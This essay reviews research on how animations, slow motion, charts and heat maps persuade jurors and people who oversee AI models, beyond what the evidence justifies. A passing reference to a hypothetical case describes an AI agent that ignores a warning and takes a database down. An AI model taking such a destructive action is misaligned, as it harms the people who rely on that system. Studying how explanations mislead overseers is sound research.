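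The animation made acquittal much more likely, with an odds ratio of 5.08. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30 of 100 jurors would acquit without the animation, the odds of acquittal are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. An odds ratio of 5.08 multiplies those odds:

$$\frac{30}{70} \times 5.08 \approx 2.18, \qquad \frac{2.18}{1 + 2.18} \approx 69\%$$

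Acquittals would therefore rise from 30 in 100 to about 69. That is a very large effect, but it makes acquittal a little more than twice as likely, not five times as likely. The increase in percentage points depends on the acquittal rate without the animation. A rate of 10% would rise to about 36%, and a rate of 50% would rise to about 84%.

The effect appeared whether or not other testimony supported the defendant. Rempel and Burke interpret this as the animation both helping and harming jurors, since it moved them toward the better-supported verdict in one version of the trial and away from it in the other. The ordinary video in the earlier invented example similarly made people more willing to accept both accurate and inaccurate explanations.

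The evidence that the two effects were equal is weaker than the evidence that the animation worked. Rempel and Burke relied on finding no significant difference between the effects, but each combination of testimony and format had only about 40 people. With groups that small, they could easily have missed a difference even if the animation raised acquittals by 25 percentage points more for the supported story than for the unsupported one. Such a difference would mean viewers were still taking the other testimony into account.

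The defendant also had an easier task than Kassin and Dunn's partisan animators. A juror can acquit without believing the defendant's story, as long as it leaves a reasonable doubt. An animation can make an unlikely sequence of events easier to imagine, and some jurors may have moved from "impossible" to "unlikely but possible". Whether that change was an error depends on how strong the contrary testimony was.

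### Verdicts and the right answer

A change in verdicts alone doesn't show that a visual persuaded jurors more than its accuracy justified, so it matters which of these experiments had a standard for what jurors should have believed.

Kassin and Dunn have the best standard, because the distance from the building is physical evidence that favors one answer. Their partisan animations led people to judgments that conflicted with that evidence. Rempel and Burke's standard is weaker, since testimony that contradicts a defendant can be wrong, but their result still suggests that an animation can make up for a lack of support. Meyer also had physical evidence to compare with the films, and found no significant effect from the film that contradicted the evidence.

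Wheeler and Hartley's experiment and the plane crash result show that the visuals persuaded people, but not that they made people's judgments less accurate. The SUV accident was real, and the court ruled for the cyclist. If the driver was reckless, the group that saw the animation judged the case more accurately than the group that only read the testimony. The question of improper persuasion doesn't arise for the null result from Bennett and colleagues, because the film didn't change verdicts.

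Verdicts are also a crude measure of belief. Suppose jurors convict only when they are at least 90% sure, and an animation makes everyone 5 percentage points surer. Only jurors who were between 85% and 90% sure will switch to guilty, so the same small change in belief could change most of the votes or none of them, depending on how many jurors were in that range. Meyer's question about confidence and the percentage of blame in the Indiana case are more informative in this respect.

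### What a mock jury leaves out

Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison because of their verdict. Norris considers this lack of accountability a basic limit on what the research can establish. Without accountability, people might be less careful, and careless people probably rely more on whatever is easiest to take in.

The participants were also unusually young. In Wheeler and Hartley's sample, about 93% were between 18 and 23, 78% were women, and only two people had ever served on a jury. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. A consultant to Bennett and colleagues speculated that people who know computers well are less impressed by simulations. If so, older jurors in 1999 might have been easier to sway than the students. Many of today's jurors, like today's students, grew up with animation.

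The small number of cases is a more serious problem than the age of the participants. Rempel and Burke tested 238 people but only one murder trial. A bigger sample would give a more precise estimate of how that animation affects verdicts in that trial, but it wouldn't show how animations affect verdicts in other trials. If the effect varies from case to case, as the plane and car crash experiments suggest, an average over all these experiments would also mean little. A better design would spread the same number of participants over ten or twenty cases.

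Most of the experiments isolate the animation from the rest of a trial. A person who reads a short summary and then watches a film has little other evidence to consider, whereas the simulations in the Indiana case took up less than 1% of the tape. But the length of the trial may not explain why those simulations had no significant effect, because they also had none on the students who stopped watching after the expert's testimony and had seen only the plaintiff's evidence.

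Deliberation could weaken or strengthen a misleading film's influence. One juror who notices that the film contradicts the physical evidence can tell the others, but a juror with a vivid picture in mind may also be more persuasive. Researchers avoid group deliberation because each jury produces only one verdict. The Indiana juries, the only ones here that clearly deliberated as groups, yielded just 81 usable results from 525 students.

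Another difficulty is that researchers often change what people learn along with how they learn it. *Tea for twelve*, a master's thesis from the University of Nottingham, is an extreme example. It reports that people who watched an animation about sexual consent gave more guilty verdicts in a rape case, and agreed with fewer myths about rape, than people who watched a video about COVID-19. The animation may simply have taught them something relevant, and a leaflet with the same content might have worked as well. The problem is less severe in the SUV experiment, but an animation of an accident still shows distances and movements that a written summary leaves out. Bennett and colleagues came closest to holding the content constant, and they found no effect.

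Cross-examination is the courts' main remedy for a misleading film, but few of these experiments test it. A University of Oregon poster, *How the Use of Simulations Effects the Understandability, Memory for, and Persuasiveness*, outlines a study with three groups. The first gets an expert's testimony without a simulation or cross-examination, the second gets the simulation alone, and the third gets the simulation followed by cross-examination. The design could show whether cross-examination reduces an expert's influence. To show whether a film makes an expert harder to challenge, it would need a fourth group that gets cross-examination but no simulation.

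Judges also rely on limiting instructions, such as the one in *Serge*. Meyer, Rempel and Burke, Wheeler and Hartley, and Bennett and colleagues did not compare jurors who received such an instruction with jurors who didn't, so their results don't show whether an instruction would have prevented the changes in verdicts.

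## Why moving images change judgments

A verdict can show that an animation swayed jurors, but it rarely shows why. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, which they usually test on narrower questions than guilt, such as how predictable a crash was or how deliberate a foul looked. Some of these mechanisms have held up in repeated tests, while others are supported by a single experiment or still mostly by argument.

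### Knowing how it ends

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once you know that it happened. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) counts more than 800 papers on it. The bias causes trouble in negligence cases because the law judges people by what they could reasonably have known at the time. A doctor who missed a faint tumor on an X-ray can look careless to jurors who have seen a later X-ray in which the tumor is obvious.

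In *The Propensity Effect*, Roese, Fessel and colleagues (2006) tested whether animation makes the bias worse. They used two animations, both viewed from above, that a forensic animation company had prepared for real court cases. In one, a car tries to pass an 18-wheeler on a two-lane highway and hits an oncoming truck. In the other, a semi-trailer swerves to avoid a slow vehicle turning into its path and hits a bus. According to the University of Illinois' *Computer animations used in court colored by bias, researchers say*, the participants were 117 undergraduates. Some watched an animation through to the crash, while others watched a version that stopped before it. Others got text and diagrams, again with or without the crash. Those who knew about the crash had to set that knowledge aside and estimate how likely a crash had been when the driver made the error.

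The bias is the gap between the estimates of people who know the ending and people who don't. If the first group says 40% and the second says 30%, the bias is 10 percentage points. Roese and colleagues found that the bias was more than twice as large with the animations as with text and diagrams.

Many of the verdict experiments gave film viewers more information than text readers. This design largely avoids that problem because each format has its own comparison group, so whatever the animation reveals about speed and distance before the driver's error should affect both estimates. The main weakness is that the experiment was small. It used only two crashes, and participants were split across two formats and three stopping points, so each group probably had only about 20 people. Hindsight bias is very well established, but "double" is a rough estimate of how much animation increases it.

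Viewers whose animation stopped just before the crash rated a crash as more likely than viewers who saw it happen. Roese and colleagues named this the propensity effect. *The Visualization Trap* (Roese and Vohs, 2010) compares it to the brief feeling of "just knowing" that a hard-hit baseball will be a home run. The effect did not appear with text, or when people paged through still photos of the same traffic at their own pace. Motion therefore seems necessary, although the people with the photos also had more time to think. A lawyer takes advantage of this effect by pausing a film an instant before impact and asking whether the driver should have seen it coming.

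In the database case, hindsight bias would mostly affect how the board judges the engineers who gave the agent its permissions. After watching the database go dark, board members may find it hard to believe that nobody expected it.

### Where the camera sits

People tend to hold whoever is most visible in a scene responsible for what happens in it. Roese and Vohs mention research in which the most visible person was the one at the head of the table. In an animation, camera placement determines who is most visible.

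Norris tested the effect of camera placement in *The Influence of Angle of View on Perceptions of Culpability* (2013). Participants watched an animated collision between two cars from overhead, from a facing view or from inside a car. The viewpoint significantly changed their judgments of blame but not their estimates of speed. Norris reports in The Conversation that people who saw the collision from overhead were more likely to blame one driver, while people who saw it from inside a car seemed more likely to blame the other.

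The collision was the same each time, so at least one of these views must have moved people away from the right answer. But the viewers may still have reasoned well, because a view from the driver's seat shows things that an overhead view doesn't, such as when the other car became visible. Someone who learns that a hedge hid the other car until the last second has a good reason to forgive the driver. The experiment can't separate the effect of this information from the effect of the viewpoint itself.

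The evidence on color is weaker than summaries suggest. Wired-Gov reports that Norris found the make and color of a car could bias judgments of blame. People watched an animation in which a car going 60 miles per hour in a 40 zone swerves to avoid another that pulls out. Some saw a Range Rover Sport and others a Volkswagen family car. The make significantly affected blame when the animation was in full color, but not when it was in black and white. Whether the cars were red or beige made no significant difference. Perhaps full color made the makes easier to recognize, but even that is uncertain, because a significant result in one experiment and a nonsignificant result in another don't establish that the effects differ.

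Lawyers often show a crash from several angles in a row, and viewers might give more weight to the first angle or the last. In *Order Effects in Animated Sequences of Computer-Generated Evidence (CGE)* (2013), Norris found some effects of order, but they were "far from uniform", so a judge could not use them to choose a fair order.

### Slow motion and intent

Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016) proposed that slow motion makes an act look more deliberate because viewers feel the person had more time to think. They showed people surveillance footage of a real killing, either at normal speed or in slow motion. Viewers of the slow version were more likely to see the killing as intentional, and the University of Virginia reports that this happened in all three experiments with the footage. They found the same effect with footage of an illegal tackle in an American football game.

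Their most striking figure comes from simulated juries. The researchers estimated how often 12 randomly chosen viewers would all have favored a verdict of first-degree murder. Chicago Booth's *Viewing video in slow motion makes action appear more intentional* puts this at nearly four times as often for viewers of the slow version, while the University of Virginia says more than three times. Both numbers make the effect on an individual sound larger than it may be. Suppose that 75% of viewers at normal speed and 84% of viewers in slow motion favor the verdict:

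$$0.75^{12} \approx 3\%, \qquad 0.84^{12} \approx 12\%$$

In the simulation, which leaves out deliberation, a difference of nine percentage points between individuals would make unanimous juries nearly four times as common.

Telling viewers how much time had really passed did not remove the effect, and showing them both speeds only reduced it.

Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger (2023), in *Slow motion bias*, tested a similar remedy, an on-screen label stating the playback speed. They showed people four fouls from a college basketball game at normal, half and quarter speed, and only some viewers saw the label. People rated the fouls as more intentional at quarter speed, though the effect was fairly small in the full sample of 102. Those who saw the label gave lower ratings of intent overall, but slowing the video raised their ratings about as much as it raised everyone else's.

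A second finding may explain why the label failed. People who felt that a player had plenty of time to plan also tended to rate the foul as intentional, but their estimates of the foul's length in seconds had no clear relationship with their ratings. A clock or a label corrects the number of seconds but perhaps not the feeling that the player had time to plan. Hüttner and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead have matched their answers about planning time and intent because they answered both questions together.

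The best evidence against a general slow-motion bias comes from Mather and Breivik (2020), *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video*. They showed 60 incidents from European soccer leagues to 80 of the 100 officials who handle matches in England's top two divisions. The officials called 53.8% of the incidents deliberate in slow motion and 56.3% at normal speed. This small difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the one Caruso and colleagues would predict.

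Slow motion did lead the officials to rate incidents that had earned a red card as more serious and incidents that had earned a yellow card as less serious. If the referees on the field had generally been right, slow motion helped the officials tell the two kinds of incident apart, like the more informative video in the invented example of 50 accurate and 50 inaccurate explanations.

It is unclear why the results differ. The soccer experiment used many more incidents than the one killing and one tackle in the earlier work, so its result is less likely to depend on an unusual clip. But its clips all lasted six seconds, so those at quarter speed covered only 1.5 seconds of play. Officials who watched them saw less of the build-up, which may have contained signs of intent.

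Expertise could also protect the officials, but the evidence is mixed. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, Spitz and colleagues (2018) found that referees chose harsher penalties for high-impact tackles shown in slow motion. Mather and Breivik note that the referees' accuracy did not change.

Slow motion can also work in the attacker's favor. *Slow motion in films and video clips* describes the footage of white police officers beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. In slow motion, the violence looked less harmful and King looked more active. Viewers may see more intention in anyone whose movements they have time to study, including a victim.

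Normal speed may not be neutral either. Rossi, Montanaro and de’Sperati (2018), in *Speed Biases With Real-Life Video Clips*, found that people usually underestimate the speed of ordinary clips, by 2% to 32% on average depending on the content. Hüttner and colleagues also note that nobody has an objective measure of a player's intent, so viewers at normal speed might see too little of it, rather than viewers in slow motion seeing too much. The effect of slow motion is real in some settings, but nobody can predict its size for a new film.

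### Details that words can leave open

A witness can simply say that a car came around a bend too fast, but an animator has to give the car a particular speed, lane and angle, and choose when its brake lights come on. In the earlier skidding example, an expert could tell jurors that the car was going between 50 and 59 miles per hour, but an animation has to show it going at one speed.

These choices add up. Suppose an animation settles ten details for which the evidence is incomplete, and the animator has an 80% chance of getting each one right. If the details are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

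$$0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$$

Each choice was sensible, but the film is almost certainly wrong somewhere. Viewers may not notice, because added detail can make an account seem more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in 1983 that people often rate a detailed scenario as more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, even though the detailed scenario can't be more probable.

Roese and Vohs warn that animations can "whitewash the guesswork and assumptions" behind a reconstruction, and that a picture of one possibility makes the others seem less likely. *Concerns raised about the use of computer animations in court* (Jarrett, 2006) quotes Roese and colleagues describing the result as "a biased feeling of knowing". *Hindsight bias, visual aids, and legal decision making* (Fessel and Roese, 2011) extends the concern to any computer-generated visual, including pictures of data. That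 claim is much broader than evidence from two animated crashes can support.

The detail an animation has to include can also feed hindsight bias. The crash animations showed the road from above, so viewers could see the oncoming truck and the passing car at once. According to the University of Illinois, the researchers argue that such reconstructions give observers far more information than the drivers had. Even if every detail in an overhead view were accurate, the view would still give a false idea of what the driver could have known.

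Words can hide uncertainty too. An expert who says "59 miles per hour" without mentioning the range conceals as much as the animated car does. Roese and Vohs accept that a text also has a point of view, though they think its effects are subtler. But a careful witness can be vague where the evidence is thin, while an ordinary animation has to give every figure a posture and every moving car a speed.

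A film of a car has to show it moving at a particular speed, even when the evidence allows for several. How much such invented details mislead people is an open question. A researcher could show one group a single film and another group three films, with the car going 50, 55 and 59 miles per hour, then ask both groups how sure they are of the speed. If the first group were much surer, the single film would have hidden the uncertainty in the evidence.

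### Filling the gaps in a story

Trials often present evidence out of chronological order. A pathologist may describe the wound before anyone has explained why two people were fighting. In psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's story model, jurors arrange the evidence into a chain of causes and effects, fill the gaps from their own experience, and then look for the verdict that best fits the story.

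In 1988, Pennington and Hastie changed only the order of the evidence in a murder case to see whether it affected verdicts. In some versions, one side's evidence followed the order of events while the other side's came witness by witness. When only the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events, 78% of participants voted to convict, compared with 31% when only the defense's did. The study used no animation, so a good story can persuade people without pictures.

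Norris argues that an animation helps because it supplies a complete story, including the links that jurors would otherwise have to build themselves. He connects this to Kahneman and Tversky's idea that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it. In one of their examples, two travelers miss their flights, one by five minutes and the other by 30. More than 90% of people thought the first would be more upset, presumably because it is easier to imagine arriving five minutes sooner. Because an animation shows viewers the events, they may picture an unlikely sequence as easily as a likely one.

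Stories can also make hindsight bias worse. Roese and Vohs report that the better the story, the more inevitable its ending seems, and that even a surprising outcome can come to seem predictable once people find a coherent explanation. They also report that the first explanation people settle on tends to be somebody's intentional act rather than a mechanical cause. This would favor the board's film, in which a robot sees a warning and ignores it, over the duller account in which software cut off a line of output.

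Norris's main example is the Italian trial of Amanda Knox and Raffaele Sollecito for the murder of Meredith Kercher, a British student. Prosecutors showed a 20-minute animation, reportedly costing nearly a quarter of a million dollars, in which avatars acted out the killing. There was little dispute about how Kercher had died, but the jury had to decide who killed her and why. No security footage or definitive forensic evidence connected the defendants to the events in the film. An animation of the attack had to show someone carrying it out, so it could supply a link that the evidence lacked. The court convicted Knox and Sollecito in 2009, and Italy's highest court finally acquitted them in 2015. The case can't show what effect the film had on the original verdict.

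Norris suggests that an animation could also dominate a trial by acting as a "critical event". In some mathematical models of jury decisions, this is a piece of evidence so compelling that later testimony no longer changes a juror's opinion. If an animation has this effect, contrary evidence should matter less to jurors who hear it after the animation than to jurors who hear it before.

The story model is a well-supported account of how jurors think, but Norris's claim that animations work through it is still a hypothesis. The most direct test would check whether jurors who watched an animation often remember a witness describing links that only the animator supplied. If they did, the animation would have supplied part of their story.

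### Pictures that contain no evidence

People often treat the ease of taking something in as a sign that it is true or certain. Roese and Vohs describe experiments that separate the feeling of ease from the information itself. Researchers asked people to think of either two explanations for an outcome they already knew, which is easy, or ten, which is hard. People who gave two showed more hindsight bias, even though they had fewer reasons to find the outcome predictable. The difference disappeared when the researchers encouraged people to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room.

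Viewers can follow a clear animation without effort, and they may mistake that ease for certainty about the event. This is difficult to test with animations because they nearly always contain information about the event too, but researchers can use photographs that have no bearing on the judgment.

In *Nonprobative Photographs (or Words) Inflate Truthiness* (2012), Eryn Newman and colleagues showed people the names of celebrities and asked them to decide quickly whether the claim "This famous person is alive" was true. Other people judged the claim "This famous person is dead". Some names came with a photograph of the celebrity at work. When the name was unfamiliar, the photograph made people more likely to accept either claim. A photograph can't be evidence that someone is both alive and dead, so this is an unusually clear case of images persuading people beyond the evidence they provide.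 Photographs had a similar effect on trivia claims, such as one about whether giraffes can jump.

A short verbal description of the celebrity raised belief about as much as a photograph did, which suggests that anything that makes a claim easier to think about can make it seem truer.

The effect occurs under narrower conditions than it first appeared to. In *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (2015), Newman and colleagues replicated it several times when the same people judged some claims with photographs and some without. It disappeared when each person saw only claims with photographs or only claims without them. A claim seems to gain credibility when it feels easier to process than the claims around it. Illustrating one finding in a report of ten might therefore make that finding more credible, while illustrating all ten might have very little effect.

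### The brain-image dispute

For several years, the best-known evidence that pictures make weak claims convincing was *Seeing Is Believing* (2008), a study of brain images by David McCabe and Alan Castel. They gave students short articles about brain research, some of which contained bad reasoning. One article concluded that watching television improves math ability because watching television and doing math use the same region of the brain. Students rated the reasoning more highly when the article included a brain image than when it included a bar graph or no picture. McCabe and Castel thought the images appealed to people because they gave a physical basis to an abstract mental process.

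The finding spread widely and seemed to be a warning for courts, where lawyers sometimes use brain scans as evidence. Robert Michael and colleagues tried to build on it and failed, then tried to repeat the original result. *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (2013) reports their ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. When they combined their data with the original data, they concluded that a brain image has little to no influence on whether people believe an article.

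The larger body of data deserves much more weight than the original data. It rules out an effect large enough to justify the early alarm, though brain images may still have persuaded some people.

In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015), Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to good and bad explanations of human behavior. The added text made both kinds seem better, but adding a brain image as well had no further effect. People were apparently responding to the idea of a scientific explanation, which the text had already given them.

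Pictures therefore persuade only under some conditions. A picture may add nothing if the words beside it are already persuasive, and Bennett and colleagues suspected this was why their crash simulations didn't change verdicts. The photographs in Newman's experiments did affect judgments, but mainly quick ones about unfamiliar subjects, and only when people could compare claims that had photographs with claims that didn't. Anyone who expects a visual, such as a chart of an AI model, to mislead people should be able to explain how it would do so.

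The brain-image dispute is much less relevant to animation. A still image of a brain has no sequence of events, no playback speed, and no person who appears to make a choice. Its failure to persuade is no reason to doubt the propensity effect or the effect of slow motion, which should be judged on their own evidence.

### Motion, narrative or only a picture

These mechanisms make different demands on a medium.

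| Mechanism | What it needs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity effect | Motion | It disappeared when people paged through stills |
| Slow motion and intent | Motion | Only moving images have a playback speed |
| Forced speed and timing | Motion | A single still can leave both open |
| Story model | Narrative, in any medium | The order of evidence changed verdicts without pictures |
| Order of views | A sequence of pictures | The views need not tell a story |
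| Viewpoint and color | Only a picture | Any picture has a viewpoint, though Norris tested animations |
| Forced posture and position | Only a picture | A drawing of a person has to put the arms somewhere |
| Ease of processing | Only a picture, or a few words | Photographs and descriptions had similar effects |

Hindsight bias doesn't fit any of the three categories, since people show it after reading a single sentence about how an event ended. Roese and colleagues found that animation increased the bias, but they compared animation with text and diagrams. The increase could therefore have come from the motion, the clarity of the images or the more vivid ending. Comparing the animation with stills of the same crash, as Roese and Vohs describe for the propensity effect, would help separate these possible causes.

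## What user studies of AI explanations found

Most visual explanations that overseers see today are still charts and heat maps, which are static and usually don't tell a story. Researchers have tested many of them on ordinary users, and the results seem to conflict, in large part because the studies measured different things. Some asked people whether they trusted a model, while others checked whether people accepted its good answers and rejected its bad ones.

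### A model that fails every Black man

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, deliberately built a bad model to predict whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It ignores grades and test scores, and predicts failure for every candidate who identifies as a Black man and a pass for everyone else. On data from about 20,000 real candidates, it is right 93.7% of the time. That is less accurate than predicting a pass for everyone, which would be right 94.8% of the time because so many candidates passed.

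Each of 83 participants judged whether eight candidates would pass. One group saw a candidate's profile, the model's prediction, and basic information about the model, including the prestigious university where it was developed. A second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. A third group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates. All the information was accurate, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

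The third group agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. It also reported more trust in the model than the first group did (25.3 against 16.8 on the researchers' scale). In the first group, 12 of 28 people wrote that they had noticed a problem with race or gender. Fewer did so in the groups that saw more, and nobody in any group fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

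The content of the extra panels was also misleading. Showing every fact about a candidate implies that the model used them all. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped to hide that the model would have failed every Black man. Some participants may have reasoned sensibly from this misleading selection of facts. The experiment can't separate that from the effect of the amount of information, and it had no text-only version to show whether the charts mattered.

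The accuracy figure also gave people some reason to follow the model, but nothing in the panels was evidence that it was fair. Yet ratings of its fairness across race rose from 3.9 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale in both groups that saw more information. This result looks most like persuasion beyond accuracy, but the groups didn't differ significantly on the other three fairness questions. Correll and colleagues also never showed anyone a fair model or a less faithful explanation. They measured agreement and feelings, and their results can't show whether the panels made people worse at telling good models from bad ones or just more agreeable toward any model.

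### Charts that make bias easier to see

More information can also lower trust in a bad model if it is the right information. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) ran a series of surveys with 818 people about a model that recommends whether to approve loans. In a test set, the model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Participants saw charts explaining its recommendations for seven applicants. They then answered factual questions, such as which fact about the applicant had mattered most, and rated the model's fairness and their trust in it.

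The first part of the study compared six common kinds of chart. Those that stated the size and direction of each fact's influence gave an average comprehension score of 39, while those that left people to infer it gave 23. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, although the correlation was modest, at −0.28. They seem to have trusted it less because they noticed the discrimination. Each additional point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust:

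$$0.27 \times (-2.35) \approx -0.63$$

Apart from this route, comprehension had no significant link with trust.

Correlations like these can't establish causes, so Kaufman and colleagues then ran three controlled experiments. They report results as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.20 puts the average member of the higher group above 58% of the lower group, and a $d$ of 0.44 puts that person above 67%.

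| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating values that a chart had left implicit | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the unfair model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Redesigning the chart, with the same unfair model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The second experiment is the most encouraging because it varied the quality of the model, and people trusted the better model more. With a readable chart, people with no special training could tell to some extent which model deserved their trust.

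The third experiment kept the unfair model and still raised trust by almost half as much. The more trusted design included extra graphs that appeared when people pointed at a fact, while the less trusted one was simpler and had no axes. As in the bar-exam experiment, more detail went with less suspicion. But the extra graphs also gave people information about how the model's output would change if the applicant's details were different, so the increase can't all be attributed to form.

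The experiments also had no group that saw the fairer model through a confusing chart. Without that group, they can't show whether a confusing chart makes people unable to tell the two models apart or makes them more trusting of both.

Self-interest had a much stronger association with trust than any of the charts did. People trusted the model more when they thought it would approve them for a loan, or when they expected a rejection and agreed with it. Together, these beliefs had an association with trust of $d = 1.26$.

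### Feeling that one understands

Kaufman and colleagues also asked participants how well they thought they understood the model. These self-ratings had a correlation of only 0.33 with scores on the factual questions, so they accounted for about 11% of the variation in those scores. This is a problem for studies that measure only self-rated understanding.

Truss and colleagues tested whether people felt they understood AI models better when charts came with text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Their 128 participants rated seven explanations of AI models, once with only the chart or heat map and once with the text beside it. On a five-point scale, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the text, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding improved for all seven explanations. An earlier run with 63 people and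 an older model, GPT-4o, gave similar results, so the effect on ratings seems reliable.

Nearly all of the gain in trust went along with the gain in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text could have helped people understand the charts or given them an illusion of understanding. The experiment didn't test comprehension or ask anyone to decide whether a prediction was right. None of the texts was deliberately wrong, so the experiment also doesn't show whether text that misread the chart would have raised the ratings as much.

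The texts also gave people new reasons to trust the models. GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to mention any accuracy improvements reported in the source studies. For example, it wrote beside a heat map of a circuit board that such maps had raised factory inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. (Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to spotting faulty boards and passing good ones.) Someone who trusts the prediction more after reading that may be responding reasonably to evidence.

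That text was about 200 words long, which takes most people about 45 seconds to read. Yet participants spent only 5.3% longer on the pages with text, a difference that was not statistically significant. The text may have reduced the time they spent puzzling over the chart. They may also have skimmed the text and felt reassured that an explanation was there.

### Heat maps that point to the wrong place

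Researchers have long suspected that an explanation can reassure people without informing them. Correll and colleagues mention earlier research on "placebic" explanations, which look informative but contain nothing useful. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the studies that followed. Some found that even incorrect explanations raised trust, while others found that nonsensical ones lowered it. In later experiments, people given deliberately wrong explanations performed worse at identifying birds, classifying architectural styles and solving logic puzzles. People in the architecture experiment still did worse when they later worked without the AI.

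Newer research on language models has produced similar results. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which people often found a model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even though the answer was wrong.

These experiments compared right explanations with wrong ones, but real explanations are usually somewhere in between. The tasks also often let people rely on their own eyes or common sense. Baer and colleagues avoided both problems by varying the explanations' fidelity in steps, on a task where intuition was useless. They showed 200 people jagged curves and told them that an AI sorted the curves into two classes. Each curve's class depended on a single peak or valley, hidden among random ones of similar size. A heat map marked where to look. There was no AI, so the researchers knew what a correct map should show and could shift the highlighting by a chosen amount.

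Participants practiced on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each guess, and then predicted its answers for 20 more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Overlap between the highlighting and the true feature | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Maps with 70% overlap were almost useless to these participants, even though most of the highlighting was in the right place. The drop from 100% to 85% was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a drop of nearly 15 percentage points. All the maps had the same colors, smoothness and general appearance, so people could not tell from a map's style that it was inaccurate.

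People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their performance only when the heat maps were fully correct. An overseer's feeling of understanding is therefore not a reliable sign that a heat map is sound.

High fidelity didn't guarantee understanding, however. Some people with perfect maps predicted very well while others stayed close to chance, and only 14 of the 51 could correctly describe what distinguished the two classes. The experiment shows that low fidelity harms understanding, but not how strongly a false map persuades, because Baer and colleagues tested prediction rather than willingness to accept the AI's answers.

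### The same reasons as a picture or a text

None of these experiments compares a picture with a text that gives the same reasons. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* They asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some got no explanation. Others saw how much each fact about the student had counted toward the suggestion, shown as colored highlighting on the data, a bar chart or a written description.

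Bar charts and text explanations both made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Among people with no experience of AI, the odds of switching were 4.9 times as high with a bar chart as with no explanation, and 6.5 times as high with a text explanation. These estimates are very rough, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.2 to 20.7 for the bar chart and 2.0 to 21.7 for the text. Highlighting had no significant effect.

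The bar charts and texts also came from a later round of the study, which used suggestions from a working model instead of scripted ones. Any difference between either format and highlighting or no explanation could therefore be due to the change of system as well as the change of format. The fairest comparison is between the bar chart and the text, and it gives no sign that the chart was more persuasive.

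Since the AI was wrong on four of the 15 students, Spillner and colleagues could also check whether people switched at the right times. Across all formats, people switched 48% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right, and 34% of the time when it was the other way around. The figures for particular groups are more worrying:

- People without AI experience who read a text switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong.
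- People with AI experience who saw a bar chart switched 53.0% of the time when the AI was right and 59.0% of the time when it was wrong.
- People with AI experience who read a text did better, at 51.1% and 36.9%.

The analysis was exploratory and these groups were small, so another experiment could easily rank the formats differently. Still, the analysis gives some reason to doubt that pictures are always more dangerous than text. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier research that found the opposite, that misleading visual cues often persuade people more than errors in text. In that research, a wrong picture and a wrong text together doubly misled people, while a conflict between the two made people question the AI. If so, adding text to a chart could protect people or harm them, depending on whether the text repeats the chart's mistake.

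Participants in the dropout study spent less than five seconds on the explanations in 44.8% of cases, and 87% of participants missed an instruction that the researchers had hidden inside one. They took about twice as long when the AI disagreed with their first choice. Many people apparently check an explanation only when its conclusion surprises them.

### Better decisions without better judgment

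Explanations can still improve decisions. Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that explanations improved people's performance across many studies. In the dropout study, participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% on their first choice to 72.3% on their final one, although these averages include people who saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation. Participants would have been 73.3% accurate if they had copied the AI every time.

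*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how decisions can improve even if people are no better at spotting errors. When written explanations accompanied an AI's advice, people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9% without explanations. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, down from 40.0%, but this decrease was not statistically significant. The paper reports an overall improvement but cautions that this isn't evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

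Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose both changes are real and the AI is right with probability $p$. Per 100 decisions, the explanations add $4.7p$ correct ones and take away $2.3(1-p)$, so they help when

$$4.7p > 2.3(1-p), \qquad \text{that is, when } p > 0.33.$$

Most useful systems pass that test easily. But if accepting wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, the second term becomes $23(1-p)$, and the AI has to be right more than 83% of the time. The same explanation could help someone who sorts routine applications and harm someone who checks an AI for rare, serious failures.

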